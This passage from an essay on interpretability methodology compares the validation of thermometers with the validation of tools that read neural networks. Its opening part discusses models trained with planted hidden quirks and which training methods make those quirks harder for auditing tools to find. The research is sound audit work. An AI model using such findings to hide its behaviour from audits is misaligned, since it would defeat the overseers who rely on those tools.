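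A similar relationship appeared in 19 of the quirky models, where the rank correlation between the logit lens's success and the score on a test of general knowledge was 0.76. The correlation is high, but it comes from few models with only three quirks, and the training method may affect general knowledge and the logit lens's success separately.

These findings seem to conflict with the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues found that training on preferred answers keeps a model closer to the original, which should make its behaviour easier to read, yet the students of such models were the hardest to read. But the evidence on damage is mainly about the logit lens, while the figures for students come from activation oracles. The logit lens was also an exception in the first study, where integrated training didn't hide the preference for Italian food from it. So a model can probably become easier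 to read with one technique and harder with another.

To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues recommend averaging the weights of the altered model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_altered

With q = 1 the model keeps the full behaviour and all the damage, and with q = 0 it has neither. The researcher looks for a value in between that keeps enough of the behaviour. This brings the test model's general abilities closer to the original's, but the behaviour still comes from deliberate training.

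### From planted behaviours to ordinary models

An instrument may find a planted behaviour because the training that planted it left unusually obvious traces. It may miss one because the training damaged the model, or because the behaviour is as hard to find as a natural one. Researchers can therefore infer little about ordinary models from a result on a single altered model, even when they know exactly what was planted. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each instrument on models made in many ways, with the strength of the behaviour held constant. An instrument that succeeds on all of them is less likely to depend on the traces of one training method.

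They also recommend including students as difficult cases, partly because they take few resources to make. Oracles identified the quirk in 6.0% of cases for students of models trained on preferred answers after the original training, compared with 10.8% for models with integrated training. The students are therefore at least as hard to read, but that doesn't show they are realistic. Integrated training changes only one late stage of a model's development, and nobody has a collection of naturally occurring hidden behaviours to compare either kind of model with. Behaviours that arise earlier in training might be even harder to find, as Szablewski and colleagues expect, and larger models may have more complicated hidden behaviours.

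The most practical obstacle is the need for the original model. The strongest results came from comparing an altered model with the original, and performance was often poor without that comparison. For the preference for Italian food, scores varied widely with how the quirk had been planted when the oracles had access to the original, but were roughly the same for every version when they did not. Developers worried about a behaviour that emerged during ordinary training often have no otherwise identical model without it, so the results obtained without a comparison are more relevant to them.

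## Testing instruments where the answer is not known

Developers examining an ordinary model have to judge their instruments without knowing the correct reading. Physicists once had the same problem with thermometers, and their solutions suggest several tests for instruments used on networks. A bad instrument can pass any one of these tests, but the reason it passes usually differs from test to test.

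### Checking a thermometer without knowing the temperature

To check a thermometer we need to know the temperature, and to know the temperature we need a thermometer. The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang calls this circle the problem of nomic measurement, where "nomic" means "concerning laws". Lecture notes on his book, NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, set it out step by step. We want to measure a quantity X that we can't observe, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury. This requires a law

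X = f(Y)

To find or test f, we would have to know both Y and X, but X is the quantity we wanted the thermometer to measure.

The choice of f mattered in practice. Thermometers with different liquids all read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, but they disagreed in between:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc compared thermometer liquids by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what the temperature should be. Equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees, for example, should give a mixture at 50. In a mixture that should have been at 40 degrees, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so De Luc preferred mercury. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature, and testing that would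 have required a thermometer that everyone already trusted. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were warmer than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler.

In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault devised a test for thermometers that hardly relied on theories of heat. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, which he called comparability. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass failed the test. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, one mercury thermometer read 360.5 and another 354.0. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees. Regnault therefore used only air thermometers above 100 degrees.

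According to Chang, this test assumes only that a real property can't have two values in the same situation. If two thermometers in one bath read 360.5 and 354.0, we know at least one is wrong even if we don't know the bath's temperature.

However, as Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out, Regnault hadn't proved that the air thermometer was correct. Suppose every air thermometer showed T²/100 instead of the true temperature T. They would still read 0 and 100 at the fixed points and agree with each other everywhere, but they would read 25 in a bath at 50 degrees. The test can also be inconclusive, because several types of thermometer might each agree among themselves but disagree with the other types, or no type might pass.

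This test is easy to misapply to networks, because a program run twice with the same random seed returns the same number whatever it measures. Researchers learn more by changing something that shouldn't matter, as Regnault did with the density of the air. For example, when Bayat Makou and colleagues drew fresh prompts of the same kind, ACDC returned different circuits for copying a word. Even without knowing the true mechanism, researchers can tell that none of those circuits could be *the* circuit for the task.

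### Agreement among different instruments

Regnault compared thermometers of one type. Agreement between different types is stronger evidence, because a fault in one mechanism is unlikely to appear in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of testing whether objects expand when heated. A mercury thermometer itself works by expansion, so physicists can avoid the apparent circularity of using one by first checking it against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which doesn't depend on the law being tested.

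Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, describes the newer philosophy of measurement as coherentist, meaning that it looks for justification in how well measurements and theories fit together. In the encyclopedia's account, measurements have to fit what we already know about the quantity, which is a reason to believe the instrument measures the right thing. They also have to agree across instruments, environments and models, which is a reason to attribute the result to the object instead of the instrument. Neither requirement depends on knowing the true value. Chang adds a historical argument that people improved imperfect standards over repeated rounds. They began with a rough sense of hot and cold, used it to build crude instruments, and then used the instruments to correct that sense.

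The value of agreement depends on how independent the instruments are. Suppose that each of n instruments has its own random error of typical size s, and that all of them share a bias b. The average of their readings is then off by about

b ± s/√n

Using more instruments reduces the second term but doesn't change the first. For example, six of the ten estimators of intrinsic dimension gave similar values for a 70-dimensional shape, and all six were far too low. Someone who didn't know the true dimension might have trusted the majority.

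Thermometry had the same problem at very high temperatures. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his critics rejected his scale in favour of others. According to the lecture notes from NYU, Chang considers those other scales just as poorly established and says their main strength was that they agreed with each other. Instruments can also agree because people adjust them until they do, just as two clocks set by each other will show the same time even if both are wrong.

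Isaac argues in *Escape from Zanzibar* that some measurement techniques let the world "push back" against this tendency. One technique uses precision to find systematic errors, some of which researchers can turn into noise. Researchers who study neural networks could do something similar by varying a setting that is usually fixed. For example, if they standardised Llama's activations in half the runs, the participation ratio would jump between 1.5 and 89, showing how much it depends on that choice.

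### Agreement across methods, distinctness across traits

Psychologists can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly either, so they often validate a questionnaire by checking whether different methods of measuring the same trait give consistent results (convergent validity). In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added the requirement that measures of different traits should differ even when the method is the same (discriminant validity). If questionnaires on anxiety and on honesty correlate more strongly with each other than the anxiety questionnaire does with an interview about anxiety, they are probably recording something about how people fill in questionnaires.

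In Li and Subramani's study, circuits of attention heads and MLPs fail this test. The circuits that two attribution methods found for the same task overlapped less than the circuits that one method found for two different tasks. The tasks are the traits here, so the circuits depended more on the method than on the trait. Testing only one method on one task would not have revealed this problem.

Reblitz-Richardson found another failure of distinctness in Qwen2.5-7B. Directions computed from two datasets, one about ethics and one about morality, had a cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. This was no evidence that the model treats the two concepts alike, although that seems plausible for concepts so close. Random directions with the same covariance as the activations had similarities of up to 0.995 at the 95th percentile, compared with 0.26 in OLMo, because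 one coordinate dominates Qwen's activations and almost any direction drawn from them points mostly along it.

A bad instrument can pass both parts of Campbell and Fiske's test. Two methods may agree because they use the same flawed examples, and two traits may look distinct because their examples differ in something irrelevant, such as sentence length. The test also requires researchers to know in advance which traits are different. If a model uses the same components for two tasks, a correct instrument will fail the test of distinctness.

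### Positive controls

Before concluding that a signal is absent, a researcher should check that the instrument can detect one. Reblitz-Richardson studied how language models decide to refuse requests. He asked whether the direction that separates refusing from complying lies inside a "moral subspace", which consists of all combinations of three directions computed from texts with moral content. For a direction of length one, the instrument's reading is the length of its projection onto the subspace, which is 1 if the direction lies inside and 0 if it is perpendicular.

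As a positive control, each moral direction was left out in turn and projected onto the subspace built from the others. These directions are moral by construction, so they should give high readings. At the last token before OLMo's answer, they gave 0.40 to 0.47, while the 95th percentile for random directions with the same covariance as the activations was 0.557. The moral directions didn't stand out from random ones, so a low reading for refusal would have been uninformative.

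The cause was the small number of directions in which the activations vary at that token, with a participation ratio of 14.7. In a space with k equally important dimensions, a random direction's squared projection onto three of them averages 3/k. A typical reading is therefore about

√(3/14.7) ≈ 0.45

With 4,000 such dimensions it would be about 0.03, and a reading of 0.45 would be striking. The calculation also shows that Reblitz-Richardson's note is slightly off in describing the control as projecting below random directions, because 0.557 is a high value among them. The control projected about as much as a typical random direction, which is still enough to disqualify the instrument at this token.

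Instead, Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal direction with the direction for the model's moral judgement. Their similarity was at most 0.10 in OLMo, which Reblitz-Richardson interprets as active separation. That seems too strong, because in about 15 equal dimensions, roughly three in ten pairs of random directions are at least that close to perpendicular. The result is evidence against a strong link between the two directions, but a similarity this low could easily have arisen by chance.

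A low participation ratio doesn't always disqualify a position. At the corresponding token in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, the ratio was 12.8 after standardising, but the positive control scored 0.53, above the random threshold of 0.48. A position therefore has to be judged by its positive control, since the ratio only indicates where trouble is likely.

The note describes five other failures, each of which at first produced a plausible number:

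| Mistake | Models | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming that one huge coordinate distorts every reading | Llama | The distortion was absent at the token that mattered |
| Comparing with random directions that all resemble each other | Qwen, Llama | The random directions scored close to the maximum |
| Adding up attributions without the model's rescaling step | OLMo | The parts added up to 3.05 times the whole |
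| Comparing a response that could change with one already at its limit | GPT-OSS | One side never changed in any test |
| Comparing models at a layer where one has already decided | Llama, OLMo | Most of the difference disappeared at an earlier layer |

The attribution error got past an existing check. The parts should have added up to 1.0 times the whole, but the check only rejected totals below 0.90 and had no upper limit, so a total of 3.05 passed. OLMo rescales each module's output before adding it to the token's vector, and including this step in the calculation brought the total to 0.9999.

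Reblitz-Richardson draws four rules from these cases, including calibrating each instrument with positive controls. Another rule is to test a confusing result on a different outcome that the same intervention should change. For example, patching Llama with the content of another request changed its refusals erratically, which suggested that the patch was broken. But the patch changed the model's moral judgements consistently, so it was working. Refusals had little room to change because Llama already refused 83% to 100% of the requests.

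The third rule is to calculate, before an experiment, the smallest effect it could detect. In GPT-OSS, adding reasoning in favour of complying changed none of seven refusals. If such reasoning worked a third of the time, seven failures in a row would still happen about 6% of the time. With a graded series of arguments, the strongest changed six of ten refusals, and five of ten in a repeat. The fourth rule is to state where an intervention happens relative to the layer at which the model commits to a decision. On a scale that compares pushing a model towards refusal with pushing it away, Llama and OLMo differed by 1.03 at layer 16 but by 0.26 at layer 12, before Llama had committed.

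This evidence all comes from one research programme and four models, and each failure appeared in only one or two of the models. Reblitz-Richardson can't say how many errors the rules missed, but does report one. An earlier paper by the same author claimed that late layers were 7 to 15 times as fragile as early ones, but adjusting for the size of the activations reduced this to about twice. A fresh rereading after publication exposed the mistake, and Reblitz-Richardson doesn't claim the rules would have prevented it.

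A bad instrument can pass a positive control if the control is easier to detect than the signal of interest. In the two-bit example, a linear probe passes a control that tests whether it can recover x₁, but on the same activations it does no better than chance at predicting whether the bits differ. The control has to resemble the unknown signal in strength and form, and researchers often don't know the form.

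### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Even a working instrument returns numbers that are hard to interpret without a scale. *How High Is 0.6?* places a probe's score between a floor and a ceiling. Let T be the property, I all the information that the model receives, and O a restricted part of it that the researcher chooses. The floor is the share of T's variance that the best possible prediction from O explains:

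floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

The ceiling is the same expression with I in place of O, and the headroom is the difference between them. The probe's recovered share is

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The main test case was the transformer that combines the results of several studies. Each study reports an estimated effect and the variance σᵢ² of its sampling error. The studies' true effects also vary, with a variance τ² that the model isn't given and has to estimate. The probe's target is the logarithm of the total precision, Σ 1/(σᵢ² + τ²). The floor uses only the reported variances, so a score above it is evidence that the model has inferred something about τ².

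As we saw, the score fell when the data became noisier, but so did the ceiling. The floor rose slightly, from 0.01 to 0.09, so the recovered shares before and after the change were

(0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) ≈ 0.78

(0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) ≈ 0.82

Headroom can shrink because the floor rises or because the ceiling falls. The floor rises when the property depends less on the hidden quantity, τ². If σ² is 0.1, raising τ² from 0 to 0.5 cuts a study's precision from 10 to 1.7, but if σ² is 10, the precision only falls from 0.100 to 0.095. Noise may also hide τ² from any observer, which lowers the ceiling. Most of the change here was in the ceiling.

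Conditional probing measures what activations add to a baseline. The activations recovered 95% of the possible gain both times, but the possible gain halved, so the measured gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The measured gain alone would have suggested that the representation had become half as good.

The same network's recovered share before the change is either 78% or 95%, depending on the calculation. The 78% figure uses the exact ceiling of 0.82. The 95% figure uses linear predictors throughout, and the best linear predictor given the full input reaches only 0.63. A ceiling that is too low inflates the recovered share. Both calculations support the conclusion that the representation did not get worse, so the before-and-after comparison is more trustworthy than either percentage.

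The paper then re-examines four published claims about what language models and Othello-GPT represent. For the language models, the floor comes from a simple predictor trained only on fragments of the input text, such as short strings of letters. For Othello, it comes from a summary that records who placed each disc and when, but omits which discs were flipped. Scores for places are shares of variance, and the others are accuracies.

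| Claim | Floor | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Location of places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 |
| Othello board, black and white, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello board, mine and yours, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth, trained on number comparisons and tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 |
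| User's age, gender, education or social status | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

The claim about geography holds for the world and the United States, where the probes recovered 63–77% of the headroom, but not for New York, because numbers and borough names in the text predict location about as well as the activations. For Othello, the linear probe for black and white did worse than the summary without flips, while the probe for "mine" and "yours" recovered 92% of the headroom. This is consistent with the network storing ownership relative to the current player.

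The claim about truth holds in part. Within two datasets of number comparisons, wording alone predicted whether a statement was true with 97–99% accuracy, so a high probe score there is little evidence that the probe detects truth. Transfer to other kinds of statement is a better test, because cues in the wording rarely carry over. Probes trained on number comparisons were 97% accurate on translations between Spanish and English. But probes trained on statements about cities and tested on the negated versions were only 75% accurate for a model with 13 billion parameters and 37% for one with 70 billion (guessing gives 50%). In the successful transfers, the training data combined statements with their opposites, such as "larger than" with "smaller than". A probe trained on only one kind may learn a cue that reverses in the other.

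For user attributes, the floor explains nearly all of the result. The conversations came from language models instructed to play users with certain attributes, so the text itself revealed the attributes. A text classifier trained on one model's conversations did worse on another's, with accuracies of 76–90%, which suggests that it had partly learned the first model's style. These conversations can't show whether the model under study has an internal representation of its user, and the paper doesn't conclude that it lacks one.

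How strict this test is depends on the floor. In Othello, a summary that gives only the square's position and the move number has a floor of 0.62. Adding the most recent moves raises it to 0.66, and adding who placed each disc raises it to 0.80. The linear black-and-white probe recovers 33% of the headroom above the weakest floor, 24% above the next, and −30% above the strongest. A researcher who used only the weakest floor would have reported a modest success, even though the probe scores below the strongest one.

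Probes that learn the task themselves can also pass. The paper's nonlinear probe for black and white recovered 45% of the headroom, although the network seems to store ownership and the probe has to work out the colour. The 45% also depends on the probe's training. The probe was trained on about 4,700 positions per square and reached 89% accuracy, while Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe reached about 98%. With that accuracy on the same positions, the share would be roughly 90%.

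### What should leave a reading unchanged

Researchers who change an instrument need to decide beforehand whether the reading ought to change. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, gives a formal version of this requirement for instruments that are themselves trained models. A measurement is stable if, for any two legitimate versions m₁ and m₂ of the instrument and any observation o,

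m₁(o) ≈ m₂(o)

where ≈ allows for harmless changes of scale, such as a change of unit. Different training runs and different sensors for the same quantity count as legitimate versions. Changing the target from air temperature to surface temperature doesn't, because then the instrument measures something else.

The case study uses two linear models trained to infer temperature from air-quality sensors. Both use humidity, but they use different gas sensors. The models had similar errors on later data, similarly reliable margins of error and similar sensitivity to noise, so they would seem interchangeable in a standard evaluation. Yet the gap between their outputs changed systematically with the true temperature. Žliobaitė concludes that the outputs shouldn't count as measurements of temperature, and that we can't tell from the disagreement alone which model is at fault.

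That is a strict standard. Mercury and alcohol thermometers also disagree by an amount that depends on the temperature, but a conversion table corrects for this because each reading on one corresponds to a fixed reading on the other. Systematic disagreement is more serious when no such table exists, such as when two circuit methods select largely different components. It is hard to dispute Žliobaitė's more general point that nobody can establish stability by examining a single trained model, however accurate it is.

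For networks, the changes that shouldn't affect a measurement depend on the quantity being measured. Rescaling a network's weights without changing its function shouldn't affect a measure of the function's complexity, but it can change sharpness, so sharpness fails this test. Using a different random seed for the probe shouldn't change which ELMo layer seems to encode parts of speech better, but it did when the layers were ranked by accuracy.

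Setting a component to zero and replacing it with an average are types of ablation that test different things, so a difference in circuit size between them is not a fault in the instrument. Deciding which changes in method can legitimately alter the result depends on what the researcher wants to measure, and someone could protect a bad instrument by claiming that every inconvenient change measures something else.

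Sometimes only part of a reading stays the same when the measuring method changes. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which transformations preserve their information, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Lengths keep their ratios when we convert units. Converting temperatures between Celsius and Fahrenheit keeps equal intervals equal but changes ratios, so 60 °C isn't twice as hot as 30 °C. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness preserves only order. Voita and Titov's code lengths are closest to the Mohs scale, because the lengths varied with the probe but the code for random tags was always longer than the code for real ones. It is therefore safer to claim that one code is longer than another than to claim that it is six times as long.

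Reasonable corrections can also contradict each other. Reblitz-Richardson tried two ways of removing the effect of outlier coordinates. With standardisation, the refusal direction projected onto the moral subspace by 0.20 and the control directions by 0.10. With the outlier coordinates deleted, refusal projected by 0.21 and the controls by 0.45 to 0.55. Refusal therefore looks more moral than the controls under the first correction but less moral under the second. In such cases, Reblitz-Richardson recommends measuring at a different token or with a different prompt format, because there is no principled way to choose between the corrections.

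A measurement has to change when the network changes, as well as stay stable when the instrument changes. Otherwise, an instrument that always returns the same number would pass every test. The exact intrinsic dimension is one example, since it is zero for every language model.

### Predicting something new

We value thermometers because a single number predicts what will happen in other situations. If a thermometer reads higher on one object than on another, the first will cool and the second will warm when they touch, whether they are made of iron, wood or water. We can therefore test a thermometer without knowing any true temperatures. Water shrinks as it warms from 0 to about 4 degrees, so a water thermometer reads lower at 3 degrees than at 1. It would predict the wrong direction of heat flow between objects at those temperatures, and putting them in contact would reveal the error.

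An instrument for networks would meet this standard if its readings were simple, other researchers could reproduce them, and they predicted, in many contexts, something outside the procedure that produced them. Few of the readings discussed so far come close. The spanning-tree estimate of dimension predicts fairly well which image models will suit a linear classifier. Attribution scores can predict how ablating a component will change a model's behavior on new sentences, but both kinds of prediction hold only for a narrow range of uses.

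Prediction alone is too easy a test, because a simpler method may predict just as well. The probes for user attributes were up to 98% accurate, but a classifier that counts short strings of letters and words did equally well without using the model. Predicting a user's age from such conversations therefore doesn't require examining the network's internals.

The same comparison has been made for SAEs, and in tests by Korznikov and colleagues, random directions detected concepts almost as well as trained ones. But a method may only tie with a simple baseline because of a problem with the task, as probably happened at the two layers where trained SAEs barely did better than an edit that changed nothing. The comparison is informative about SAEs only if some method can do well on the task.

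The reverse mistake is also possible, because a reading can be useful without describing the mechanism its name suggests. The thermometers that showed T²/100 would predict the direction of heat flow perfectly, since the hotter object would still read higher. A text classifier that recognises a writer's style may predict the writer's age as long as style and age are correlated.

Interventions need baselines as well. An earlier experiment steered Llama by adding a "harmfulness" direction to its activations, and 23% of its replies switched between complying and refusing. This suggested that the direction controls the decision. Reblitz-Richardson later ran a similar test on 100 requests and compared the direction with 20 random ones of the same length. The harmfulness direction switched no replies, while the 95th percentile for the random directions was 61% of replies at one strength and 83%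 at another.

Counting switched replies would thus rank random directions above the harmfulness direction. But the harmfulness direction shifted the model's preference towards the safe reply on every request, and the model already preferred that reply on most of them. The random directions mainly weakened the model's preferences, many of which were weak enough to reverse. The count therefore measured how easily the replies could be disturbed and gave little evidence of what the harmfulness direction represented in the model.
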